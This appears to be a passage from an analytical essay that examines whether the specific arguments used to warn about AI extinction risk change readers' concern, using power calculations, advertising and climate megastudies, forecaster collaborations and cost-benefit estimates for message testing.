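None of these experiments gave people different reasons for expecting AI to cause extinction. The opposite messages had different conclusions, and the tests of harms changed the danger. Ward and Johanna mostly changed the presentation. The strategies in the petition study shared the conclusion that people should sign, but they were techniques that could serve any cause, and the AI had to find the reasons. The three messages on existential risk in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* are close in subject, but they were short slogans, and the ranking shows only which ones people preferred.

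The only direct comparisons of reasons are the four essays from 2016, AI Impacts' ten arguments and Wilson's pilot, where no reason clearly did better than the others.

A defender of the exposure explanation can therefore accept that a reassuring text has a different effect from an alarming one, that some harms mobilise people more than others, and that a story about a person has more effect than a table of numbers. But they must maintain that, among serious texts arguing that AI could cause a catastrophe, the choice of reasons makes little difference to readers' concern if the texts are otherwise similar. On this view, readers become more worried when they take in the conclusion and notice that somebody has made a serious case for it, largely regardless of how good the case is.

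That claim differs from Salem's, which looks too simple after the experiments with opposite messages. Under the revised claim, readers pay attention to what the text says. This is also more plausible, since most people cannot check an argument about superintelligence and may sensibly treat the existence of a careful case as evidence in itself.

The concession could make the claim impossible to refute. Whenever one text did better than another, a defender could attribute the difference to its vividness or credibility, not its reasons. But reasons are often what make a text vivid or credible. If every such case counts as style, the exposure explanation becomes true by definition.

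An experiment could avoid this by keeping the story fixed and changing only the explanation. In every version, an AI copies itself out of a company's data centre and brings down the power grid. One version explains that the AI had a goal it couldn't reach if anyone switched it off. Another explains that the company skipped its safety tests to beat a rival. A third gives an explanation that plainly doesn't follow, such as that the AI had become very good at chess. If the third version raised as much concern as the others, readers would not be weighing the reasons. If it raised much less concern but the first two were about equal, the explanation would have to make sense, but choosing between two competent arguments would make little difference.

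## Whether the arguments are equal or the studies too small to tell

An experiment like that would also need enough readers. If the two competent explanations did about equally well among 50 people each, a defender of the exposure explanation could say they were equally persuasive, while a defender of the content explanation could say the study was too small to show which was better. Every comparison of arguments so far is open to the same disagreement. Resolving it requires working out how large a difference would have to be for each study to detect it.

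### The smallest difference a study can reveal

A study's power is its probability of producing a significant result when there is a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The threshold for significance is 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference between two essays is exactly that large, the observed difference will fall below the threshold half the time by chance, so the power is only 50%. For 80% power, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all.

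The 2016 experiment had 3,627 participants and five essays, so about 725 people read each one. Slate Star Codex doesn't give the standard deviation of their ratings, but 2.5 points is a reasonable guess. A commenter called switchnode found that on several of the questions, 15% to 20% of people had chosen 1 or 10. If the ratings had been spread evenly from 1 to 10, 20% of people would have chosen 1 or 10 and the standard deviation would have been 2.9, so the actual standard deviation is probably a little lower.

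With a standard deviation of 2.5, each essay's average has a standard error of 2.5/√725, or 0.093, and the gap between two essays has a standard error of 0.131. A true gap would have to be 2.8 times that, or 0.37 points, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. The average rise in concern was only 0.5 points. If one essay raised concern by 0.6 points and another by 0.4, the first would have raised it 50% more, but the experiment would have had about a one in three chance of detecting the difference. A researcher who corrects for testing all six pairs of essays would need a true gap of about 0.46 points for the same 80% chance.

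Alexander favoured Urban's essay because his own had somewhat fewer readers whose concern rose by three points or more, the effect of Cantor's had shrunk over the month, and some commenters couldn't stand Cohen's. He suggested sending Urban's to people "at the risk \[of\] overinterpreting noise", and the calculation supports his caution.

The AI Impacts poll, with about 45 readers per text, had far less power. If individual changes in the risk estimate had a standard deviation of 15 points, the gap between two arguments would have a standard error of 3.2 points and would need to be about 9 points for the poll to detect it reliably. The average rise was 1.3 points, so even an argument that raised the estimate five times as much would probably not have differed significantly from the average one.

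The standard deviation of 15 points is an assumption, and it may be too high. Since 65% of people gave the same estimate twice, the others would need to have moved by about 25 points each to produce it. Some did (one participant went from 26% to 0), but that seems a lot for a typical change. The conclusion holds even with a standard deviation of 5 points, because the smallest detectable gap would then be 3 points, still more than twice the average rise.

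The table gives the same calculation for the other studies that compared texts. The standard deviations are all rough.

| Study and measure | People per text | Standard deviation | Smallest detectable gap | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex, concern (1 to 10) | 725 | 2.5 | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023, concern (0 to 10) | 50 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Wilson's pilot, reported change (−1 to 3) | 25 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
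| AI Impacts, risk estimate (0 to 100) | 45 | 15 | 9 | 1.3 |

To detect a gap half as large as the average rise, researchers repeating the 2016 experiment would need about 1,570 readers per essay, a little over twice as many as Alexander had. The short arguments in the AI Impacts poll barely moved people, so detecting such a gap there would take more than 8,000 readers per argument, or over 80,000 for all ten.

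### What would show that arguments are equal

A larger study that found a difference would support the content explanation, but if it found none, the exposure explanation would still need positive evidence that the essays were equal. Researchers usually look for such evidence with an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, they choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider too small to matter. If they chose it afterward, they could pick one that was just wide enough. They then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference fits inside the margin. They normally use a 90% interval, which leaves a 5% chance of error at each end.

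The 2016 experiment couldn't have passed a demanding test of this kind. Even if two essays had finished with identical averages, the interval for the difference between them would have run from −0.22 to 0.22 points, and 0.22 is more than 40% of the average rise. With a margin of 0.1 points, a study would need about 10,700 readers per essay to have an 80% chance of showing that two truly equal essays differ by less than the margin. If researchers also collected a rating from everyone beforehand, and individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about 3,900 readers per essay would be enough.

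Testing essays in pairs also answers a rather narrow question. Someone who could write any of a hundred essays mostly needs to know how much arguments differ in general, which is the spread between arguments. The averages in a study vary partly because the true effects differ and partly by chance. These two sources of variance add up, so researchers can find the first by subtracting the second:

**spread² = variance of the observed averages − sampling variance**

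Each average's sampling variance is the square of its standard error. A multilevel model does essentially the same subtraction, but handles groups of different sizes properly.

In the Existential Risk Observatory's second round, the rises in concern for the seven items had a variance of 0.091. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 2, each item's standard error would be 0.28, and sampling error would account for 0.080 of that variance. The remaining 0.011 implies that the items' true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.11 points, or 9% of the average rise. But with only seven items, the data are compatible with any value from zero to 0.6 points. The estimate also depends on the standard deviation assumed for individual changes. It would double to about 0.2 points if that were 1.5, and fall to zero if it were 2.5.

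PedroS's count allows a similar estimate for 2016 without an assumed standard deviation. The share of readers who became more concerned was 63.5% for Urban's essay, 63.4% for Alexander's, 61.9% for Cantor's and 64.3% for Cohen's. The variance of these shares is about 1.0. With 725 readers per essay, chance alone should produce a variance of about 3.2, so the shares differ less than they usually would if the essays were equally good. Subtracting 3.2 from 1.0 gives a negative number, which statisticians treat as a spread of zero.

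If the true spread were more than about 3.3 percentage points, shares this close together would occur less than one time in 40. The essays were about 13 points ahead of the placebo on this measure, so the spread is probably no more than a quarter of the average effect. If blank first answers inflated the count, they inflated it for all four essays alike, and removing them hardly changes that fraction. The count also ignores how far people moved, which is a more serious weakness. An essay that moved some readers by four points would look no better than one that moved the same number of readers by one point, and Alexander noticed a shortage of large jumps among his own readers.

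Alexander's test of the averages supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. If the essays' true effects had a standard deviation of 0.25 points, half the average rise, a single test of all four would have given a significant result about 80% of the time, compared with only about 30% for a standard deviation of 0.1. The 2016 experiment had too few readers to rank the essays, but if serious essays differed greatly in their effects, it would probably have shown signs of it.

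It is unclear how far this extends to other essays, because four arguments are a small sample. Even if researchers knew the exact effects of four arguments, the spread among all arguments could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly four times the spread among those four. With 40 arguments, the range narrows to between 0.8 and 1.3 times. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 2, a study of 40 arguments with 300 readers each would have about an 80% chance of detecting a spread of 0.1 points. Its total of 12,000 readers would be large for research on AI risk but well within what researchers manage on other subjects.

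### How much messages vary on other subjects

The best evidence on how much messages differ in their effects comes from political advertising. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 146 experiments from the archive of the company Swayable. They tested 617 ads supporting Democratic candidates in the 2018 and 2020 American elections, with over 500,000 respondents. Each experiment randomly assigned people to watch one of a campaign's ads or a placebo, such as a public service announcement about smoking. Respondents then said how likely they were to vote for the candidate, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100.

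Each ad had only a few hundred viewers, fewer on average than each essay had readers in 2016, so the individual results were very noisy. With 617 ads, however, Hewitt and colleagues could separate chance from real variation by the same kind of subtraction, and they concluded that the real spread between the ads' effects was roughly half the average effect. Their data included every experiment that met their criteria, so the estimate isn't biased by researchers publishing only their successes.

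Some of that spread comes from comparing ads for different candidates at different times, so the table uses their estimates of the variation within a single experiment, which is closer to comparing essays by one blogger. The last three rows apply the same approach to the studies of AI risk.

| Texts compared | Average effect | Estimated spread | Spread as a share of the average (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
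| Ads, 2018 | 2.3 points | 1.3 | 56% (33–80%) |
| Ads, 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 points | 0.4 | 31% (0–66%) |
| Ads, 2020, presidential | 0.85 points | 0.33 | 39% (12–56%) |
| Existential Risk Observatory, seven items | 1.2 points | 0.11 | 9% (0–50%) |
| Wilson, four texts | 1.5 points | 0.17 | 11% (0–68%) |
| Slate Star Codex, four essays (share more concerned, minus placebo) | 13 percentage points | 0 | 0% (0–26%) |

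The AI risk texts seem to vary less than the ads, relative to their average effects, but this difference is uncertain because most of the ranges overlap. The averages for the Observatory and Wilson also include any survey effect. If that effect accounted for half of the Observatory's rise, the spread would be 18% of the real effect instead of 9%.

The 2016 estimate doesn't have this problem, because it subtracts the placebo. But those four essays were likely to be unusually alike, because Alexander was looking for the best essay available and had already left out the bad ones. Campaigns often test ads because they don't know which are good. Ads also differ in who speaks, what they are about and whether they attack anyone, while the four essays made much the same case. A spread of 40% or 50% is therefore more plausible across all kinds of AI risk messages than across competent arguments that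 AI could cause extinction.

Experiments on persuasion in general suggest much larger differences. Two communication researchers pooled 1,149 studies of 30 choices that writers face, such as whether to tell a story, use humour or mention opposing arguments. The better option was typically ahead by about a fifth of a standard deviation (equivalent to a correlation of 0.10). This is small by the field's standards, but on a concern scale with a standard deviation of 2.5, it would be half a point, as much as the whole average rise in 2016. Alexander would almost certainly have found a gap that large.

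So his essays probably differed less than the pairs of messages in a typical persuasion experiment, and those published differences are probably also too large. An experimenter studying humour will write one version with jokes and one without, and has every reason to make the contrast obvious. The two researchers also warn that studies with small effects may never have reached them. In the complete Swayable archive, the largest spread between ads was only about 0.03 standard deviations. Voters' opinions of presidential candidates are no doubt harder to shift than opinions about AI, so the ratio of spread to average effect is probably a better guide here than either absolute figure.

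### Whether anyone could have picked the winner

Even if arguments do differ, evidence from other subjects gives little reason to think an experienced writer could pick the best one without running an experiment. Hewitt and colleagues had research assistants code the ads for features that scholars and campaign professionals believe are important, including tone, emotion, testimonials and the use of facts. They checked 39 possible links between a feature and an ad's success, and only one held in every set of elections where they tested it. Ads that were pushier about telling viewers what to think improved opinions of the candidate in both sets of 2020 races, but they didn't have a consistent effect on voting.

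The *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* reports that, within a single set of elections, the main features together explained up to 39% of the variation in effects on voting. However, the features that worked in 2018 mostly failed in 2020, which limits the usefulness of this finding. Hewitt and colleagues also cite a study of presidential ads by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), which found at best limited evidence that the messenger, the sender or the tone made a difference.

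The 30 choices about how to write a message were just as unreliable. For 28 of them, the range expected to contain the next study's result 95% of the time included both an advantage and a disadvantage. In print, stories did slightly better than other formats on average (a correlation of 0.055), but the next study could easily find that they did worse, by as much as 0.127. Looking only at a particular audience or kind of message barely made the results more consistent. This is a reason to be less confident that Ward's result for stories about individual victims would hold for a different set of stories.

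Even the advantage of facts may depend on which AI model supplies them. That advantage looked fairly solid in Hackenburg and colleagues' study of petitions. But in two survey experiments with 19,145 people, prompting models to rely on information made Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT much less persuasive.

In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) compared 17 short interventions on 31,324 Americans. The most consistently effective one told people that collective action works and that taking part feels good, and it raised advocacy by up to 10 percentage points.

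The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) reports that an advisory group chose the 17 from about 60 proposals by researchers and practitioners, partly by how effective it expected them to be. Even so, a message about the historical guilt of rich countries had no significant effect on any kind of advocacy. Madalina Vlasceanu, a senior author, said that she and many others had long assumed that people had to be scared before they would act, and that this turned out to be wrong for collective action.

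These results vary more than chance would produce. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 1,700 people, and 17 equally effective messages would typically differ by about 4 percentage points from best to worst on an action that half of people take. The best message's effect of 10 points is well beyond that, although it comes from whichever outcome that message affected most. But the interventions ranged from writing exercises to videos about climate policy, so they differed far more than two essays on AI risk do. Even a study of this size would often miss a difference of less than 5 points between two messages.

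Which message wins also depends on what the researchers measure. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, an earlier contest across 63 countries, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues found a different winner for each outcome. Making climate change feel closer strengthened people's beliefs most, but only by 2.3%, and writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised support for policies most, but only by 2.6%. Negative emotions, which did poorly in the American contest, increased information sharing most, by 12.1%. No intervention increased the number of trees that people planted through an effortful task, and several reduced it. Beliefs and policy support are the outcomes closest to concern about AI risk, and even the best climate interventions had small effects on them.

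One result hints that people can predict which arguments for AI risk will do badly. In the AI Impacts poll, Grace and Young thought the weakest real arguments were those about black boxes, large impacts and the dynamics between multiple agents. All three were among the worst at raising estimates, and only the argument from expert opinion is singled out as worse. If these four were the bottom four of the ten arguments, three arguments picked at random would all fall in that group only about one time in 30.

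However, the poll was too noisy for good judgement to predict its results well. Chance added an error of about 2.2 points to each argument's average. If the arguments' true effects had a spread of 0.65 points, half the average rise, even the predictions of someone who knew those effects perfectly would have correlated at only about 0.3 with the results. Grace also named the weakest arguments when she reported the results, and people who know an outcome tend to remember their predictions as more accurate than they were.

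The same noise affects the pattern at the top of the list. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as the speed of change and the spread of catastrophic tools, raised estimates more than arguments about dangerous new agents. Three arguments of each kind had about 135 readers between them, so the poll could reliably detect a difference between the two kinds only if it were around 5 points or more. The pattern is still a more promising lead than the rank of any single argument, and researchers could test it on new readers without deciding which of the ten arguments is best.

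## Whether the result holds for machine learning researchers and for people who already know the topic

The less familiar readers in the 2016 experiment seem to have changed their views more than the rest, but that fits either explanation, because they were new to both the topic and the arguments. People who know the topic but not the arguments are more useful to study. Many Americans have now heard that AI might be dangerous but not why, and many machine learning researchers have never read the case for worrying about the systems they build. If the arguments, rather than the topic, raise concern, a good argument should still raise concern in both groups.

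### A topic that is no longer neglected

In April 2023, about one in eight participants in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys named AI as a possible cause of extinction. When Quinnipiac asked Americans in a September 2026 poll how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 73% were somewhat or very concerned. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports this result alongside five other survey questions about AI, all of which drew more negative than positive answers. In the Pew Research Center survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021.

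Concern about extinction has probably grown less than these numbers suggest. The Observatory asked people to come up with threats themselves, while Quinnipiac named the threat. Quinnipiac's respondents could also choose "somewhat concerned" if they were only slightly uneasy, and 35% chose that answer. Awareness on the Observatory's measure had reached only 34% by 2026. Pew asked about AI in daily life, so its respondents may have been thinking of jobs or privacy.

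Most Americans say they are worried when a pollster raises the subject, but about two-thirds don't think of it unprompted. If an essay works by reminding people of the risk, it should still affect most of them, but if it works by telling them for the first time that serious people fear AI, it should affect fewer of them every year. The 38% who are already very concerned also can't score much higher on a scale of concern. Repeating the 2023 studies now would show whether the effect has shrunk.

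### The Harvard audience

The best recent evidence on familiarity comes from a public event at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, for example that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

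Kestin and Soares gave the audience the same anonymous questions before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. The respondents' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and the middle person's answer moved up by one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. A few people near the middle can cause a jump like that, and 61% of the audience chose the same range both times.

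Average confidence in the estimate also rose, from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

How much people moved depended on how much they had already heard about the arguments.

| Prior familiarity | People | Estimate rose | Stayed the same | Fell | Average change (percentage points) |
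|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

The one person who had heard nothing about the topic also moved up. If the experts had been as likely to move up as everyone else, the chance that none of the ten would move up was only about 1%. The drop among the experts comes from two people and could easily be chance.

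In 2016, readers who already knew the topic may have changed their views less because they were more worried to begin with. At Harvard, familiarity had no significant correlation with people's estimates before the event, so higher starting estimates don't explain the pattern there. A flaw in the survey might explain it, because Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the talk, when people it had surprised could have concluded that they hadn't known much before.

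The simplest version of the exposure explanation does not easily account for this result. Everyone there had chosen to attend a talk with "everyone dies" in its title, so AI risk was already on their minds when they answered the first survey. Most of the newcomers still raised their estimates. Something during the hour must have moved them, such as the arguments, the speaker's evident seriousness or a wish to give the answer he wanted.

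Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the newcomers were persuaded or being polite. Kestin and Soares calculate that the newcomers' shift was 512 times more likely under their best-fitting hypothesis than if rises and falls were equally likely. The figure is 2⁹, because nine rises and no falls would then have a 1 in 512 chance. This makes chance a poor explanation, but it has no bearing on politeness. Kestin and Soares also treat the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs, but a charismatic speaker could produce the same link with weak arguments. The experts heard the same speaker and none of them moved toward his view, which is better evidence against politeness, though people with firm opinions may feel less pressure to please.

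Self-selection also limits the result. Before the event, the typical attendee put the risk at about 50%, whereas the median answer was 5% when researchers asked AI scientists nearly the same question in 2023. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and some of them may have left because the talk didn't impress them. Soares also had an obvious interest in the outcome. It seems that an hour on the subject can accompany a sizable rise in concern among newcomers who are open to the idea, and little change among people who know it well. The result doesn't show how a sceptical audience would respond, or whether a different speaker with different arguments would have done as well.

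The ten "experts" said they were also experts in the arguments about AI risk. They may not have known much about machine learning.

### Field's machine learning researchers

Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 took part. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5, before and after a short reading. One statement was that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and another was that we can always turn an AI off if it behaves badly.

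Field assigned the readings at random. One was an excerpt from Stuart Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook, on how hard it is to give AI the right goals. Another was from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a well-known warning mostly about other technologies. The third was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose for its vivid and emotional picture of the near future. The comparison group read the WIRED article on blocking malicious uses of AI.

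After reading the texts, the researchers were slightly more concerned about AI risk on average, but neither this change nor the differences between the texts were statistically significant. The researchers found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Field suggests that a text can't easily shift experts' worldviews.

Field's null result doesn't show whether researchers are harder to persuade than the public, because his experiment was far too small. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, which is a guess, Field could have reliably detected only a gap of about 0.7 points or more between two texts. Even if he had combined the three AI risk texts and compared them with the WIRED article, he would have needed a gap of about 0.55. The half-point rise in the 2016 experiment is equivalent to only 0.22 points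 on Field's shorter scale. If researchers had responded as Slate Star Codex readers did, the combined comparison would have had about a one in five chance of detecting the effect.

Field's questions about concepts are more informative. Of his participants, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the idea that an AI with almost any goal will seek certain things, such as its own survival. Participants who knew the idea were a little less likely to think that others overstate the risks (a correlation of −0.23). Field infers that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. If he is right, a good explanation might reduce it.

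But people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about it, so the concern may have come first. The safety researchers could also account for much of the correlation by themselves. They knew the concepts best, and their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.6, compared with 3.3 among academics and 3.6 in industry. A better test would be to teach the concept to people who don't know it and see if they change their minds, but an excerpt that takes less than five minutes to read barely teaches it.

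The researchers' comments on the readings suggest that some of them were judging the reasons given. Several objected to extending a trend line into the future, almost certainly with Aschenbrenner in mind. One pointed out that if Moore's law continued long enough, transistors would be smaller than the smallest meaningful length. Another complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". A member of the public might find the same passage alarming because of its graph rather than its reasoning.

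Field also cites about 100 interviews that Vael Gates conducted with AI researchers, mostly in 2022. The researchers preferred technical material by other machine learning researchers to philosophical material, but people aren't always persuaded most by the material they prefer. AI researchers' opinions may also have changed since Field's survey, in which only 27% agreed that existing methods could produce AI better at science than the best human scientists.

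### Months of argument between forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute has run much stronger tests than a few minutes of reading. From June to October 2022, it held a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events a year or two ahead) estimated the chances of various global disasters. It paid them for persuading one another. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%.

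Some participants blamed the format. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one recalled hastily written notes, waits of more than a week for a reply and mostly anonymous teammates. Another doubted that comment threads were adequate and had wanted to set up calls.

The institute's next project addressed most of these complaints. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI, including safety researchers. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31. The sceptics were asked to read *Most Important Century*, a series by Holden Karnofsky about how AI could transform the world, and most of them attended question sessions with AI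 risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's view.

| Estimated chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, average | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, average | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' estimates barely changed, and whether they rose or fell depends on which average one uses. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public responded after the release of GPT-4. Only one clearly cited a better understanding of the evidence, in this case about how often other species died out after humans appeared.

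Both groups seem to have understood each other's arguments and still disagreed. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked them at the end for the best arguments on each side, their lists largely matched. The sceptics could explain that AI systems might seek power whatever their goals, and that competition might make companies careless, but they gave these arguments less weight. They distrusted theories with many steps and expected the world to change slowly.

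This is a problem for the exposure explanation, because few people have had more exposure to AI risk than these sceptics. A defender can answer that most of the effect comes from the first encounter, which the sceptics had already had in the tournament. That is plausible, and the Harvard results fit it. But after that encounter, the typical sceptic still put the risk at about one in 800. If exposure reliably made people think AI was likely to kill them, that estimate should have been higher.

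The lasting disagreement is just as much of a problem for the view that good arguments persuade people. Both sides heard the same arguments from people the institute had chosen for their ability to make them, and their final forecasts still differed more than a hundredfold. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for confirming evidence when nobody will be able to check their forecast for decades. The arguments for high risk may also not be good enough. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argued that when a long, complicated argument fails to move smart people with good track records, that is an extremely strong sign against it. For the sceptics, the objections may also have cancelled out the case for concern, although the concerned participants heard the same objections and should then have ended up closer to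 the sceptics.

This result supports only limited conclusions. The institute recruited the sceptics from people whose estimates were still below 1% in the tournament, so an undecided researcher might well be easier to persuade. The project also had no comparison group. It measured probabilities, not concern, and one sceptic remarked that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Stubbornness isn't unique to this subject either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that only about 34% of scholars in other fields who had worked with their opponents said that anyone's beliefs had shifted, and another 41% said it was complicated.

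The sceptics said a demonstration would shift their views. One of the questions that mattered most to both sides was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. But Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. Part of the reason is that someone who now puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher. A larger chance would by itself make today's estimate higher than 0.1%.

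Forecasters have since changed their minds about AI in response to events. Superforecasters in the tournament had given only a 9% chance to the score that AI went on to reach on MATH, a test of mathematical problems, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. In a later panel, experts, superforecasters and members of the public rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that between mid-2025 and nine months later, superforecasters raised their ratings by 0.39 levels, experts by 0.20 and the public by 0.07.

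These are forecasts of how much AI will matter, for better or worse. But the panel's estimates of danger depend heavily on how fast AI improves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid up to 2030, and 2% if it is slow. An expert who becomes convinced that progress will be rapid therefore has reason to raise their estimate several times over. No essay in these studies has raised estimates by nearly that much.

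### Borrowing results from the public

Field's survey appears to be the only randomized comparison of AI risk arguments on machine learning researchers. It had no true placebo text, so it could not test whether almost any serious text raises researchers' concern. The evidence for that finding comes from other groups, including when it is used to plan outreach to researchers.

Researchers might respond differently from the public because they can check at least the claims about current systems, so an argument that looks careful should impress them less. Many of them also already know that prominent colleagues are worried, and they may have more settled opinions. A commenter on the tournament results noted that the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question used odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that this probably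 mattered less for the experts, most of whom already had considered views. A short text may also more easily change the answers of people who are so sensitive to the form of the question.

If so, a typical text would raise concern less among researchers than among the public, and a text with a mistake in it might lower their concern. The choice of argument could then matter more for researchers than it seems to for everyone else. This is a guess, but it would take little effort to have a few researchers check a text for errors before anyone sends it to hundreds of them.

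A proper trial would need about 210 researchers per text to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in 2016, on Field's scale and with the standard deviation assumed above. With three arguments and a placebo text, that is about 830 people. If the same share of them finished as in Field's survey, the organisers would have to invite more than 10,000. A trial of this size is possible, since the 2023 survey of AI scientists had 2,778 participants. Detecting a difference between two arguments that is half as large as the 2016 effect would take four times as many people per text, and the whole trial would then need more participants than the 2023 survey had.

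## How much effort choosing the argument deserves

An organisation that pays for a large trial could instead spend the money on showing an existing text to more people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that AI safety advocates are turning to social videos, after a decade in which wealthy tech donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Anyone planning such a campaign has to decide how much, if anything, to spend on finding the best argument first.

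How much effort the choice deserves depends mostly on how much the arguments differ in effectiveness. If all serious texts work equally well, testing them wastes money, because the winner is no better than a text picked at random. If they differ a lot, a small test can do more good than a much larger advertising budget.

### What a test can gain

Suppose an organisation tries *k* messages on separate random groups and then uses whichever did best. On average, the true effect of that message will be higher than the average message's by

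**expected gain = E(max of k) × spread between arguments × √reliability**

E(max of k) is how far the best of *k* messages typically stands above the average, in standard deviations, if their true effects follow a bell curve. It is 0.56 for two messages, 1.03 for four, 1.42 for eight and 1.77 for sixteen, so each doubling adds less than the one before. The spread is in points of concern. Reliability is the share of the variation in the test results that comes from real differences between the messages:

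**reliability = spread² / (spread² + standard error²)**

The standard error here is that of one message's average. Chance spreads the results out, so the winner appears to lead the average message by E(max of k) × √(spread² + standard error²). Only a fraction of that lead, equal to the reliability, is real. Multiplying the apparent lead by the reliability gives the formula, which is why it contains a square root.

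A realistic price for recruiting participants is roughly $8 each. In its proposal on Manifund, Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 people for an American and a British study with eight conditions each. For simplicity, suppose that all of them take part in a single test of eight messages, with 200 people per message. Suppose also that the average message raises concern by 0.5 points, as in 2016, and that individual changes have a standard deviation of 1.5. The average change for each message then has a standard error of 1.5/√200, or 0.106.

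If the spread is 0.1 points, the top-scoring message will seem to lead the average message by about 0.21 points. The reliability is 0.47, so about 0.10 points of that lead are real, which is 20% of the average effect.

| Spread between arguments | Reliability | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's real lead | Gain over the average message | Outreach budget at which the test pays for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
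| 0.02 points | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.005 | 1% | $1.25 million |
| 0.1 points | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 20% | $67,000 |
| 0.2 points | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 50% | $26,000 |

The last column is the cost of the test divided by the percentage gain. This assumes that reach grows in proportion to spending, so a message that works 20% better is worth as much as a 20% larger outreach budget.

The existing studies are compatible with all three spreads, and a single test of this size would barely narrow them down. With a spread of 0.02, the winner would typically still appear 0.15 points ahead, or 30% better than the average message. An organisation that trusted this result would believe it had found a much better argument, when the real improvement was about 1%.

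### What moves the break-even point

The $13,175 covers only recruitment. The Lab's whole project, which also included interviews and historical research, had a budget of $52,750, most of it for a researcher's salary. If a test cost that much, the break-even point would rise from $67,000 to $270,000, assuming a spread of 0.1.

Diminishing returns have the opposite effect. The first advertisements usually go to the people cheapest to reach, and later ones increasingly go to people who have already seen the message. If reach grew only with the square root of spending, the same test would pay for itself at about $31,000.

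The average effect matters too, and 0.5 points may be too high because it may include some of the survey effect. Suppose the true effect, net of a placebo, is 0.25 points. If the spread is still 0.1, the winner's lead of 0.10 is 39% of the average effect, and the test breaks even at $34,000. This calculation is right if the spread comes from comparing AI risk texts with one another, since the survey effect cancels out of that comparison. But if the spread was estimated from its ratio to the average effect in another subject, such as political ads, it should shrink along with the average. A spread of 0.05 is harder to detect with the same 1,600 people, so the winner's lead falls to 12% of the average effect and the break-even point rises to about $109,000.

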